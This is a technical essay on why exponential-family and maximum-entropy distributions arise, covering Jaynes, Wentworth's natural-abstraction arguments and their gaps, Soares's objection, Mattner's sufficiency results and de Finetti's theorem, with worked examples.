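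Tikochinsky, Tishby and Levine connected the two starting points through repeated experiments. In *Consistent inference of probabilities for reproducible experiments* (1984), they set out consistency conditions for any method that infers a discrete distribution from given averages, and found that only maximum entropy meets them. Their companion paper, *Alternative approach to maximum-entropy inference* (1984), derives the maximum entropy distribution in three separate ways without relying on a notion of entropy. It assumes only that the experiment can be repeated independently a finite number of times, which need not be large, and that the expected values are estimated from the sample averages. They describe this approach as narrower than Jaynes's but objective, because it specifies where the averages come from.

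The die shows how assumptions about repeated throws can give the exponential form without maximizing entropy. Suppose the throws are independent and all sequences with the same total are equally probable, so the total is sufficient. A three and a five have the same total as two fours, so p₃p₅ = p₄². The same holds for any three consecutive faces, so the probabilities form a geometric progression, p_k ∝ e^(λk). An average of 4.5 then fixes λ at about 0.371. This argument is a discrete version of the step in the classical proof that turns a sum over observations into a function of T.

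### Who chooses the constraints

The principle doesn't determine whether to fix the average number of spots or the average of its square, and each choice leads to a different distribution. Shalizi objects that maximum entropy is therefore not a general method for learning from data. A statistician usually has every observation. If she constrains all the observed frequencies, the maximum entropy distribution reproduces them. If she constrains fewer quantities, she assumes that the others don't matter, and logic alone doesn't justify that assumption. A physicist studying a gas can measure only a few bulk quantities, so the choice of what to constrain hardly arises.

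Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, defends maximum entropy as a rule for rational belief. He argues that beliefs should fit the evidence and otherwise spread probability as evenly as possible, because other beliefs expose their holder to avoidable expected losses. This supports the step from constraints to a distribution, but the constraints still have to come from the evidence.

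Caticha's *Entropic Inference* (2012) separates knowing that a quantity is relevant from knowing its average. Physicists don't know the exact expected energy of a gas, but they do know that energy is the relevant quantity in thermal equilibrium, so they can treat its average as a free parameter and measure the temperature with a thermometer. Caticha cites Jaynes's test for relevance. If experimenters can reproduce a large-scale phenomenon, the microscopic details they didn't reproduce are irrelevant to it.

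Caticha uses the same distinction to answer a paradox that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published in 1971. Suppose we know nothing about a die with three faces, numbered 1 to 3. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one third. But the die must have some average between 1 and 3, so we might instead find the maximum entropy distribution for each possible average and mix these distributions in equal proportions. The middle face then gets only 23.6 per cent. Caticha replies that the second method assumes the number of spots is the relevant quantity, and that this assumption is real information about the die.

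This reply weakens the claim that exponential form follows from a few averages with no further assumptions, because someone who knows that energy is the only relevant quantity already knows that a one-number summary is enough.

### Observed averages and expected values

Jaynes's method sets the expected value for the next throw equal to the average of past throws. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and examined alternatives, which lead to very different probabilities.

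The problem is clear in small samples, such as two throws of a die that average 5. Neither throw can have been a one, yet the maximum entropy distribution assigns a one a probability of 2 per cent. It also assigns a six a probability of 48 per cent on the next throw, although two throws are little evidence that the die is loaded. Porta Mana prefers to treat the throws as exchangeable and to put a prior on their long-run frequencies that favours high entropy, with a parameter L that sets how strongly. Bayes' rule then gives exact answers for any number of throws. These approach Jaynes's answer only if L is large and the number of throws is much larger than L. If L is much larger than the number of throws, the observed average has almost no effect.

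Caticha accepts that sample averages are not expected values and derives a correction. If λ has a prior density π(λ), its most probable value after n observations is the one for which

expected g = observed average of g + (1/n) · d ln π(λ)/dλ

Suppose the prior for λ is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, because most dice are nearly fair. Two throws that average 4.5 raise the expected value only from 3.5 to about 3.56, whereas 10,000 throws with the same average raise it to 4.496. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) makes a similar distinction, using information about expected values to restrict the prior and putting direct observations into the likelihood.

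Even with a large sample, a model that matches the observed average can fit the data badly. Shalizi points out that distributions in exponential families of random networks often have two peaks, with the expected value between them. Such a model matches the observed average but makes a network like the observed one extremely improbable.

### Other entropies and power laws

Maximizing a different measure of uncertainty gives a different family. Constantino Tsallis popularized one class of such measures, which depends on a number α and approaches Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1. With α = ½, maximizing the entropy means maximizing Σ√p(x). Lagrange's method then gives 1/(2√p(x)) = a + b·g(x), so p(x) is proportional to 1/(a + b·g(x))², which is a power of a linear function of g(x) rather than an exponential. For a die with average 4.5, a six has probability 37 per cent, compared with 35 per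 cent under Shannon's entropy, and a one has 6.4 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent. If we fix the mean and mean square of a continuous quantity, the result is a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom.

One argument for Shannon's entropy uses Caticha's requirement that, if we believe two systems are independent and receive information about one, including the other in the analysis should make no difference. Shannon's entropy meets this requirement, but Σ√p does not. If we fix the averages of two separate dice and maximize Σ√p, the joint probability of faces j and k is proportional to 1/(a + bj + ck)². This does not factor into a function of j and a function of k, so the dice become dependent although we learned nothing that connects them.

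The power-law families have their own version of the classical theorem. Atin Gayen and M. Ashok Kumar prove it in their 2022 paper on power-law distributions by changing what counts as sufficient. They call T sufficient for a given method of estimation if any two samples with the same T have scores that differ by an amount independent of θ, where the score is whatever the method maximizes. With the log-likelihood as the score, this is ordinary sufficiency. They also use a score due to Jones and colleagues, which depends on the data through the average of p(x | θ)^(α−1). If a smooth statistic with fewer components than observations is sufficient for that score, and the densities share a common range, then

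p(x | θ) = Z(θ) · (h(x) + w(θ)·g(x))^(1/(α−1))

Conversely, in any such family, the averages of the components of g, each divided by the average of h, are sufficient for this score at every sample size.

For the Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, α is ½, and p^(−1/2) is a multiple of 1 + (x − μ)²/3σ². Its average over a sample depends on the data only through Σx and Σx². The samples {1, 2, 3, 6} and {0, 3, 4, 5} both have Σx = 12 and Σx² = 50, so they have the same score for every μ and σ. Both give the estimates μ = 3 and σ² = 3.5/3, and the fitted distribution has the same mean and variance as the samples. But their ordinary likelihoods differ. With σ = 1, the first sample is 6.7 times as likely under μ = 2 as under μ = 4, and the second is 6.7 times as likely under μ = 4 as under μ = 2. Gayen and Kumar's Student example requires more than two degrees of freedom, so it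 excludes the Cauchy distribution, which has one and whose mean square is infinite.

Changing the score can also mean that an exponential family's short summary is no longer sufficient. Suppose each observation is the number of heads in two tosses of a coin with unknown bias θ. The samples {1, 1, 1, 1} and {0, 0, 2, 2} have the same sum, so their likelihoods are the same apart from a constant factor, and both are greatest at θ = ½. With α = 2, the first sample's score is also greatest at ½, but the second sample's score is lowest there and rises steadily as θ moves towards 0 or 1, so the sum is not sufficient for this method. Models built from f-divergences, a broad class of measures of the difference between two distributions, can also fall outside the exponential family.

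## The view that most summaries of physical systems take exponential form

Jaynes's derivation starts with averages that someone has chosen. Wentworth wants exponential form to follow from how physical systems are put together, regardless of who studies them or what they choose to measure.

### From local interactions to exponential form

Physical interactions are local, because no signal travels faster than light. So a causal graph with one variable for each small patch of a system at each moment is sparse. An influence on a distant patch must pass through every layer in between, and noise destroys most of it on the way.

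Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes the limit of this process. It considers an endless sequence of nested Markov blankets, which here are layers of variables that each separate the inside of a region from the outside. Across the sequence, any piece of information about the inside either survives perfectly or disappears.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth illustrates this with his water bottle. The bottle contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and the lid adds a few more. Given these numbers, the details of the particles hardly matter to someone across the room.

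The generalized theorem enters at this point, with the summary in the role of θ. Let X_L stand for the low-level variables and X_H for the summary. If a few numbers computed from X_L contain everything X_L reveals about X_H, then all but a limited set of exception variables should take exponential form given X_H. Wentworth hoped for a version without exceptions:

P[X_L | X_H] = (1/Z) · P[X_L] · exp(λ(X_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i)))

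P[X_L] is the distribution of the low-level variables before we learn the summary. Each feature function fᵢ involves one variable and its parents, and the summary affects the distribution only through the multipliers λ and the normalizer Z. The distribution given the summary has maximum entropy relative to P[X_L] when we fix the average of Σfᵢ. The formula is modeled on the Boltzmann distribution.

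*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* concludes that most abstractions should take exponential form in practice, because sparse causal models are common in the physical sciences. In the interview, Wentworth says that "we should be using exponential family distributions for abstraction".

### What the form would save

According to Erik and colleagues, Wentworth originally wanted a tool that finds the abstractions in a given system. Researchers could then check whether different neural networks learn the same abstractions, and whether people use them too. The obstacle was the size of the probability distributions involved. In his example of a wooden chair, one would need the joint distribution of many patches of wood in one part given the patches in another, and an explicit table of that distribution has an entry for every combination of states.

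Suppose there are 100 patches with ten possible states each, and the summary consists of five numbers with ten levels each, which makes 100,000 possible summaries. For each summary, the full table has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If the distribution given the summary factors over a graph in which each patch has two parents, 100 tables of 1,000 entries are enough for each summary, or ten billion entries in all. The exponential form needs far fewer:

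- 100,000 entries for P[X_L]
- 500,000 entries for the features, five for each patch
- 500,000 multipliers, five for each summary

That makes 1.1 million numbers, and describing the chair under a new summary takes only five more. Storing these numbers is easy, but computing Z can require adding up all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations unless the graph has a convenient structure.

The exponential form would also make abstractions easier to find. A program searching a simulation for them would need to consider only features and multipliers, and researchers examining a trained network would know what kind of object to look for.

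### The argument from nested layers

Erik and colleagues report that in May 2022 Wentworth outlined two heuristic arguments for the formula, neither of which he considered fully satisfying. One starts from the Telephone Theorem. Let X be some part of a system, surrounded by layers M₁, M₂ and so on.

1. The distribution of X given layer n + 1 is an average of its distributions given layer n: P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σ P[X | Mₙ] · P[Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁], where the sum runs over the values of Mₙ.
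2. Averaging distributions does not reduce entropy, so uncertainty about X can only grow or stay level as we move outwards.
3. Averaging is a linear operation on probabilities. The quantities it leaves unchanged should therefore be linear in the probabilities too, which makes them expected values, Σ f(x) · P[x | Mₙ].
4. If the averaging scrambles everything else, entropy rises to the greatest value that these constant expected values permit. The distribution of X then approaches (1/Z) · P[X] · exp(λ(Mₙ) · f(X)).

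In the AXRP interview, Wentworth asks why the familiar maximum entropy distributions all come from constraints on expected values, when many other kinds of constraint are possible. Step 3 is relevant to this question.

Step 2 is true only as a claim about average entropy. Suppose one value of Mₙ makes X a fair coin and another makes it certain to land heads. An even mixture of the two lands heads with probability 75 per cent and has entropy 0.56. This is more than their average entropy, 0.35, but less than the fair coin's, 0.69.

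Step 4 is the weak one, and Wentworth described the argument as hand-waving. Entropy that never falls need not reach its maximum. Suppose every layer contains an exact copy of a dial setting θ, and X is a reading with Cauchy errors centred on θ. The distribution of X is then the same Cauchy distribution at every layer. Every expected value that exists therefore stays constant, and f needs infinitely many entries at every layer, even though only one number travels outwards.

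Wentworth reported checking the result by computer on small systems. Any variable with finitely many values fits the formula if we allow enough features, as the sensor with 256 levels did, so such a check is informative only when there are few features.

He also pointed out a limitation of his argument. The layers form a single sequence, so they represent how far information has travelled but not how it is spread over the variables inside X. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect f(X) to be a sum of local terms, and the saving in the chair example depends on f(X) having that form.

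### The argument from resampling

Wentworth's other argument derives the local terms from the generalized theorem. It defines an abstraction as information that many parts of a system share. It uses Gibbs sampling, which starts with a state X⁰ drawn from the model, then many times picks a variable and redraws its value from its distribution given all the others. This wipes out information that only one variable holds, such as the velocity of a single atom in a gear. The gear's rotation speed survives because it can still be inferred from every other patch of the gear.

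Call the final state X and the surviving quantities F, so that F(X) = F(X⁰). The argument then runs as follows.

1. X depends on X⁰ only through F, so P[X | X⁰] is proportional to P[X] where F(X) = F(X⁰) and zero elsewhere.
2. P[X | X⁰] factors over the same causal graph as the original system.
3. F has far fewer components than X. The generalized theorem therefore applies, with X⁰ as the parameter and F(X) as the sufficient statistic.
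4. The resulting formula contains conditional densities at a fixed reference value of X⁰. We can replace them with the original ones, P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i)], and move the ratio into the features. This may add one component to the summary.
5. If there are no exception variables, what remains is the formula Wentworth wanted, with λ depending on X⁰.

He listed the exception variables as one shortcoming, since step 5 assumes them away. His other worry was approximation. The quantities preserved under resampling match those preserved over long distances when both are preserved perfectly, but he did not know whether they still match in realistic cases, where a little is always lost.

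Steps 1 and 3 are also hard to reconcile. The generalized theorem, like the classical one, needs a common range, but under step 1 the range of X changes with X⁰. We could avoid this by assuming that every combination of values has positive density, but then resampling a finite system for long enough removes all information about X⁰, and F is empty. The theorem can apply only if resampling stops early or the system is infinite, and in both cases the argument lacks the limits or error bounds it needs.

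### The proof that failed

*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth's yearly report on his research, announced a "satisfying proof of the maxent form for natural abstractions on Bayes nets". He planned to write up the proof as a paper and then implement the algorithms it implied. His attempt with a colleague to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, "basically did not work", but a calculation of local abstractions in an image-generating network went quite well.

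Wentworth had withdrawn the proof by March 2023. Erik and colleagues report from a private conversation that the error lay in the factorization theorem, step 2 of the resampling argument. Wentworth told them he saw an 80 per cent chance that the whole statement was wrong, not just its proof. They add that none of the theorems in his programme shows that the summaries have few components, which step 3 also needs.

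A small example shows how step 2 can fail. Suppose we toss two fair coins, A and B, and let C be 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise. The graph is A → C ← B, and the coins are independent. Suppose we then start from a state with C = 0 and resample. C stays at 0 because the coins determine it, and while C = 0, neither coin can turn to heads if the other shows heads. The coins therefore end up in each of the three remaining combinations with probability one third. Each coin shows heads a third of the time, but they never show heads together, so they are no longer independent and the distribution of the final state does not factor over A → C ← B.

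Adding an arrow from A to B fixes this example, and many such arrows could be added to a large graph while keeping it sparse. So the example refutes the step as Wentworth worded it, but some weaker version might still be true.

### What Wentworth has said since

In *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* (April 2023), Wentworth explains the Boltzmann distribution without the generalized theorem. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their velocities, so a forecaster who starts with even a slight error soon knows only the quantities that collisions conserve, chiefly energy. Almost any initial distribution ends up near the Boltzmann distribution. Wentworth expects a superintelligence to make the same forecast as a person.

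Here the summary, energy, comes from a conservation law. Collisions conserve the total energy exactly, while the Boltzmann distribution fixes only its average, but the difference is negligible in a large sample. In a Boltzmann distribution for a simple gas, the total energy typically varies by about 26 per cent for ten molecules and by less than one part in a billion for 10²⁰.

Wentworth explains this narrow spread by saying that distant regions of the gas are nearly independent, so their fluctuations average out. This explanation requires chaos to destroy information across space as well as over time. He lists the spatial version as an open problem and describes his own answers as "still pretty incomplete".

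Also in 2023, Wentworth tried to rebuild the resampling argument without perfect conservation. If the resampler runs for only T rounds, and each round redraws only variables that are not adjacent to one another, influence can travel at most T links. Two regions at least 2T links apart are then exactly independent given the starting state. The sampler works the same way in reverse, so distant regions of the starting state are also independent given the final state. He hoped to apply the generalized theorem with the final state as the parameter and the starting state as the data.

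In a chain with T = 5, for example, blocks of 90 variables with gaps of 10 between them cover nine tenths of the system. The theorem would apply if we ignored the gaps and the starting state had a short summary. Wentworth called ignoring the gaps sketchy. Even if that step worked, the formula would keep its exception variables. He also said that the cleaner form he had hoped for a year earlier probably does not work.

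He then worked mainly on natural latents. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas. It is natural if the parts of the system are independent given its value and one can recover that value from separate parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about an environment but use different latents. They give simple conditions under which one agent's latents must be functions of the other's, and show that no more general conditions guarantee this without further constraints.

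A latent can come very close to meeting these conditions without any exponential form. For example, two batches of 100,000 Cauchy readings with the same unknown centre and a width of 1 are independent given the centre, and the median of either batch locates the centre to within about 0.005. The centre is therefore almost exactly a natural latent, although the Cauchy family is not exponential.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still uses the gas as its standard example. After a short time, the best possible prediction of the gas is a Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution that depends on energy, particle number and volume. But Wentworth now considers it an open question what form summaries take in general. He writes that natural latents specify what information has to pass between parts of a system but specify much less about how to represent it. He also lists the problem of sampling a realistic low-level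 state from a high-level summary. This would first require sampling a realistic boundary around the small region of interest, which he does not know how to do.

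## The objection that the theorem assumes the summary it should explain

Wentworth's resampling argument needed a summary with few components, and none of his theorems provided one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had raised this problem with him in a chat, which Soares published in March 2023 as part of a review of Wentworth's research. Soares shared Wentworth's hope that concepts such as "tree" and "window" resemble the energy of a gas, a quantity that every good forecaster has to use. He accepted the generalized theorem as correct but objected to its premise.

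### Small Θ and small G

Soares distinguishes two quantities that can be small. Θ is the information that makes distant parts of a system independent of one another, such as the temperature of a gas. G is the summary an observer computes from the observations X, and it contains everything X reveals about Θ. In the classical theorem, Θ is the parameter and G is the sufficient statistic.

He gives three examples of G. For a gas, G estimates the energy from a sample of molecules. For a gear, it reduces the motions of the atoms in one patch to an angular momentum. For a survey of people's heights, it is the mean and variance.

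Soares argues that an exponential family is only a short step from such a G, so what needs explaining is why G exists. He thinks small summaries obviously exist all the time, and he wants to know under what conditions they exist and how to find them. The theorem doesn't help with that because it assumes a small G. He called this "akin to assuming the conclusion".

Wentworth replied that he had thought the question came down to whether Θ is small. He reasoned that if little information links distant parts, the exponential form follows and local observations are easy to summarize. Soares disagreed because the theorem's premise is about G. Wentworth then said he had been failing to distinguish Θ from G, and conceded that the step from small Θ to small G was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

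*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* omits the same step. Wentworth first writes that we should expect exponential families in most places where low-dimensional summaries exist, which his theorem supports. In the next sentence he expects them for most abstractions, without the condition that such summaries exist.

### One number in Θ, n numbers in G

The Cauchy distribution proves that the gap exists. Suppose n distant sensors each report a common centre θ plus independent Cauchy noise of width 1. Θ is one number, and the readings are independent given its value. But *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* proves that the minimal sufficient statistic of a Cauchy sample is the whole sorted list, so G has to contain all n readings.

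2n likelihood ratios are enough to recover all the readings. Let J(θ) be the likelihood at 0 divided by the likelihood at θ. J is a polynomial of degree 2n, and J(0) is always 1, so its values at 2n other points determine it. Its roots then give the readings.

For example, a single reading of 3 gives J(1) = 0.5 and J(−1) = 1.7. For any reading x, these two ratios add up to 2 + 2/(1 + x²), and the second minus the first is 4x/(1 + x²). From the ratios alone, the sum therefore gives x² = 9, and the difference then gives x = 3.

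The gap exists because G has to describe the posterior, which is a curve over all the values of Θ. Even when Θ is a single number, this curve can have a complicated shape. If the noise is normal with a known width, the log-likelihood is always a parabola whose steepness depends only on n, so the position of its peak is enough to describe it. If the noise is Cauchy, each reading adds its own bump, and n readings that are far apart produce n separate peaks.

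The gap is even wider if we measure Θ in bits. Suppose the centre can be in only k places. The k − 1 likelihood ratios against the first place are then minimal sufficient, which the lecture notes leave as an exercise. For Cauchy noise, none of their logarithms is a linear combination of the others, so a smooth G needs k − 1 components once there are at least k − 1 readings. For example, ten bits can specify one of 1,024 places, but G then needs 1,023 components.

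### How common the gap is

The Cauchy distribution is one of many exceptions. Mattner (2000), in *Minimal sufficient statistics in location-scale parameter models*, considers densities whose centre and width are both unknown, so Θ is two numbers. He assumes that the logarithm of the density is integrable over finite intervals, which excludes densities that are zero on an interval. For n readings, either this logarithm is a polynomial of degree less than n or the sorted list of readings is minimal sufficient.

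For the normal distribution, the polynomial has degree 2 and G has two components. For a density proportional to exp(−x⁴), shifted and stretched, the degree is 4 and G consists of Σx, Σx², Σx³ and Σx⁴. The logarithm of a Laplace, logistic or Student density is not a polynomial, so no summary shorter than the sorted list of observations is sufficient.

The gap is also typical of one-parameter families. Mattner (1996), in *Complete Order Statistics in Parametric Models*, starts with any family that varies smoothly with one number θ. He multiplies each density by a factor 1 + g, where g lies between −½ and ½ and varies smoothly with θ, and rescales the product. For almost all choices of g, in a topological sense, the sorted list is boundedly complete at every sample size, meaning that the only bounded function of it that averages zero for every θ is zero itself. A boundedly complete sufficient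 statistic is minimal, so in these families we can discard only the order of the data.

The distortion g can be as small as we like. For exact Poisson counts, the sum is sufficient and the sample mean is the best unbiased estimate of the variance. Under most slightly distorted versions, the best unbiased estimate is the usual sample variance. Its variance is more than 1 + 2λ times that of the sample mean, where λ is the average count, so for an average of five it is more than 11 times as large. An exact short summary can therefore disappear after a change that no experiment would detect, although the sample mean remains a good estimate.

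Mattner notes that his proof does not construct a specific family with this property. He compares such families to transcendental numbers, which are plentiful although mathematicians can identify few of them.

### What would close the gap

Assuming that Θ has only a few possible values, say k, would make the theorem unnecessary. As we have seen, G would then have at most k − 1 components. But any family of k densities with a common range is already exponential with k − 1 terms, because we can use each log-likelihood ratio as a component of g.

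Another option is to assume that all the log-likelihood ratios can be built from a finite number of functions. For independent readings from one distribution, this is exactly the condition we need, but it just restates the exponential form.

Wentworth and Lorell put conditions on the latent variable, including that one can recover it from separate parts of the system. If the recovery is exact, G can be Θ itself, so the summary no longer has to be assumed. But then no observation is possible under two different values of Θ, so the densities have no common range and neither theorem applies. If the recovery is only approximate, the densities can share a range, but an exact G need not be small, as with the centre of the Cauchy readings.

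Soares makes a similar choice about X, taking it to be a fragment of a larger system so that it leaves some uncertainty about the total energy. If X were the entire system, its energy would be both Θ and G, and the range of X would depend on Θ.

Fixing averages, as Jaynes does, does not guarantee a short sufficient summary either. Mattner (2000), in *Minimal sufficiency of order statistics in convex models*, considers all the densities for which a few chosen functions have given averages. For these densities, the sorted list of observations is minimal sufficient at every sample size. Jaynes gets a short summary only because he selects the density with the greatest entropy for each set of averages.

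*KPD is a weak obstruction* tries to avoid the classical theorem by using the fact that the order of the data doesn't matter. We can then replace n readings with their first n power sums, but that is still n numbers. For {1, 2, 3, 6} they are 12, 50, 252 and 1394, which determine the sample. To shorten the list, the essay assumes that inference depends only on the powers up to some limit, which again assumes a small G.

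Physics does supply a small G in some cases. An atom at distance r from the axle of a gear turning at rate ω has speed ωr in the direction of rotation, plus thermal motion. At equilibrium the thermal motion is normal and independent from atom to atom, so if the temperature is known, the likelihood of ω depends on the speeds v only through Σrv. Multiplied by the mass of an atom, this sum is the angular momentum of the patch, which is Soares's G. But the argument relies on the Boltzmann distribution, which is already exponential, so the theorem adds nothing to it. If the thermal motion followed a Cauchy distribution, ω would still be a single number, but G would need one number for every atom.

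A more general physical argument is that noise is often the sum of many small, independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal if the contributions have finite variances and none dominates. But a sum of finitely many independent contributions is exactly normal only if each one is normal. Mattner also covers noise that we can split into any number of independent, identical contributions, such as Cauchy or Laplace noise. If the centre and width of this noise are unknown and his condition on the logarithm holds, then either the noise is normal or the sorted list is minimal sufficient. So the argument supports approximate summaries but not the exact ones that the theorem requires.

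### Dimension, variables and Wentworth's answers

Soares objects to the step from small Θ to small G, but no theorem shows that Θ is small either. After proving the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth wrote that it was "now basically proven" that the information relevant far away has a summary with much lower dimension than the system. He added that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Erik and colleagues reply that the claim is about dimension, so the unproven part is the claim itself. They think the claim is true of our universe, but they base this on examples, because it is false of some mathematical structures.

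The Telephone Theorem doesn't limit how much information survives, so the summary can be large. For example, light crossing a room can carry an image with millions of independent details through every layer of air.

Wentworth largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that perfectly preserved quantities are low-dimensional, which he now considered "arguably not true in general at all".

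The second gap is that the amount of shared information depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the centre of mass of two particles has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the signed distance between them varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The particles' positions then have a correlation of 0.995, so each position reveals a lot about the other. But the centre of mass reveals nothing about the distance, so a physicist who uses those two variables finds no shared information. Erik and colleagues use a similar pair of particles to argue that every current definition of a natural abstraction depends on how we divide the system.

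The choice also affects the generalized theorem, though in a different way. A change of variables that doesn't involve θ leaves the likelihood ratios and G unchanged, but it can change the graph. In the Gaussian chain of ten variables, we can replace the variables with the amplitudes y₁, …, y₁₀ of ten standing waves. The exponent becomes

−½Σyₖ² + θΣcos(kπ/11)yₖ²

The amplitudes are independent given θ, so the theorem allows only one exception, compared with four for the original variables. An arbitrary rotation would link every variable to every other, so the theorem would allow all ten to be exceptions. The same single number is sufficient in all three descriptions.

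Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world. He wrote that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of spacetime, and that how we represent each patch internally doesn't matter. Erik Jenner replied that it is also reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. He added that many overlapping local changes can combine into one that involves many variables.

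Wentworth's answer is good enough for the generalized theorem, which needs only one sparse description of the system, and locality provides one. It is less convincing as a defence of his definitions of abstraction, because those are meant to identify the same quantities for every observer.

A small G can also be useless in practice. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but nobody can extract it. Soares also wanted an explanation of why summaries are easy to compute as well as small. Wentworth agreed that his results did not cover how abstractions are represented, and said he had mainly been working on that for the past month.

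Both reviews also complain that many of the results hold only in an infinite limit. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, and Soares pointed out that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and said that finite systems were harder than he expected.

### What the theorem still achieves

Soares is logically right about the classical theorem. Under its conditions, a small G exists if and only if the family is exponential, so the premise and the conclusion are equivalent. But the conclusion is much more informative, because the premise is only that some smooth summary, of any form, works at one sample size larger than D, while the conclusion is that a sum over the readings works at every sample size.

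The theorem also lets us rule out a short exact summary without examining every possible function of the data. Suppose 10,000 instruments with normal errors and 40 with Cauchy errors measure the same length, and all the error widths are known. In the sharp version of Wentworth's first theorem, the number of exception variables plus the number of terms in the exponent is at most D, the dimension of the summary. Every Cauchy instrument has to be an exception, and the normal instruments need one term, so every smooth sufficient statistic has at least 41 components. The 40 Cauchy readings and one weighted sum of the normal readings achieve that minimum.

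Even when no short summary exists, we can sometimes discard information besides the order of the readings. Mattner describes an example in which the density is a normal curve multiplied by a periodic function and only the centre is unknown. This family is usually not exponential. Suppose the period is 1. The readings 0.3 and 1.6 then have the same likelihood ratios as 1.3 and 0.6, because both pairs have the same sum and the same fractional parts. We still have to keep the fractional part of every reading, so the summary grows with the data, as the classical theorem requires.

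Wentworth could also take a small G from observation instead of proving that it exists. People recognize chairs and predict how gears will turn using far fewer numbers than there are atoms, so short summaries evidently work, and we might then use the theorem to find what form the distributions take. But this shows only that the summaries lose little information that matters to the people using them, while the theorem assumes they lose none.

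## The view that symmetry, not exponential form, is basic

One tradition in statistics starts a step earlier than either theorem, without assuming a parameter, a summary or independent observations. Bruno de Finetti began it, and Diaconis, David Freedman and Steffen Lauritzen later extended it. They ask which changes to a data set would leave its probability the same, and they derive the model from the answer. Some symmetries lead to exponential families and others don't. Fortini and Petrone (2024) review this work and call it a predictive approach, because it begins with beliefs about observable quantities.

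### Tosses in any order

Bernardo and Smith (2000), in the *Modelling* chapter of their textbook on Bayesian theory, use the example of tossing a drawing pin, which can land point up or point down. If the conditions stay the same, most people would give the sequence up, up, down the same probability as up, down, up. Variables are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and an infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite part of it is.

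Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. If we don't know how often the pin lands point up, ten ups in a row make an eleventh more likely. De Finetti proved around 1930 that, in an infinite exchangeable sequence, an unknown bias is the only possible source of dependence. If y of the first n tosses land point up, there is a distribution Q over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ dQ(θ)

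The sequence behaves as if someone had drawn θ from Q and then made independent tosses, each with probability θ of landing point up. Its distribution is therefore a mixture, which is a weighted average of the distributions for independent tosses. The parameter θ is the long-run proportion of ups, and Q is its prior. Both follow from the judgement that the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

Bernardo and Smith give a proof by David Heath and William Sudderth that uses an urn:

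1. Suppose that y_N of the first N tosses land point up. By exchangeability, every arrangement of these ups among the N tosses is equally likely.
2. The first n tosses are therefore like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which y_N bear the word "up".
3. If N is much larger than n, removing a few balls hardly changes the urn, so the draws are almost independent. For example, if half the balls are ups, the probability of drawing two in a row is 0.2222 when N is 10 and 0.2497 when N is 1,000. For independent draws it is 0.25.
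4. We don't know y_N, so we average over its distribution. As N grows, the distribution of y_N/N approaches a limit, at least along some subsequence of values of N, and that limit is Q.

### Sequences that end

The proof needs N to grow without limit. Suppose that exactly two of three tosses land point up and that the three possible orders are equally likely. These tosses are exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of independent tosses. All three tosses landing point up has probability zero, so every θ in the mixture would have to be zero, and then no toss could land point up. Bernardo and Smith show that we cannot add a fourth toss and keep the sequence exchangeable.

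Such cases are the majority for sequences of three or more tosses. If we pick the distribution of the number of ups uniformly at random, the chance that we get a mixture is two thirds for two tosses, 30 per cent for three, about 2 per cent for five and about two in a hundred million for ten. In the blog post *deFinetti’s Theorem Part II*, jeremy9959 also notes how quickly this fraction falls.

In 1980 Diaconis and Freedman showed that de Finetti's theorem holds approximately for the first few variables of a long, finite exchangeable sequence. If each of n exchangeable variables can take c values, the joint distribution of the first k is within 2ck/n of some mixture of distributions under which the variables are independent and identically distributed. The distance here is variation distance, defined as twice the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to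 any event. If the number of possible values is infinite, the bound is k(k − 1)/n.

For ten tosses out of an exchangeable thousand, the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1000 = 0.04, so the mixture's probability for any event is off by at most 0.02. For ten real-valued readings out of a thousand, it is off by at most 0.045. The bounds come from comparing draws with and without replacement, as in the urn proof, and no bound can shrink at a faster rate. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) proves tight bounds for a different measure of error that do not depend on how many values each variable can take.

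### Rotations and the normal distribution

When readings can be any real number, the theorem still holds, but the parameter becomes a distribution F, and Q is a distribution over all possible distributions. The possible distributions include Cauchy distributions with any centre, so the summary has to be the sorted list of readings. Exchangeability alone therefore does not give a short summary.

A stronger symmetry can. Suppose the probability of n readings stays the same when we rotate the point (x₁, …, xₙ) around the origin, and that this holds for every n. Bernardo and Smith state the result, that the readings are a mixture of independent normal readings with mean zero. If we assume that F has a smooth density p, the proof is short:

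1. Reordering the readings is a special case of a rotation (if we count reflections as rotations), so the readings are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, they are independent given F.
2. We can work out F from the third reading onwards. Rotating the first two readings leaves the others alone, so the first two still have the symmetry when we know F.
3. Therefore p(x)p(y) depends only on x² + y². Taking logarithms gives a sum of a function of x² and a function of y² that depends only on x² + y², and only straight lines do that.
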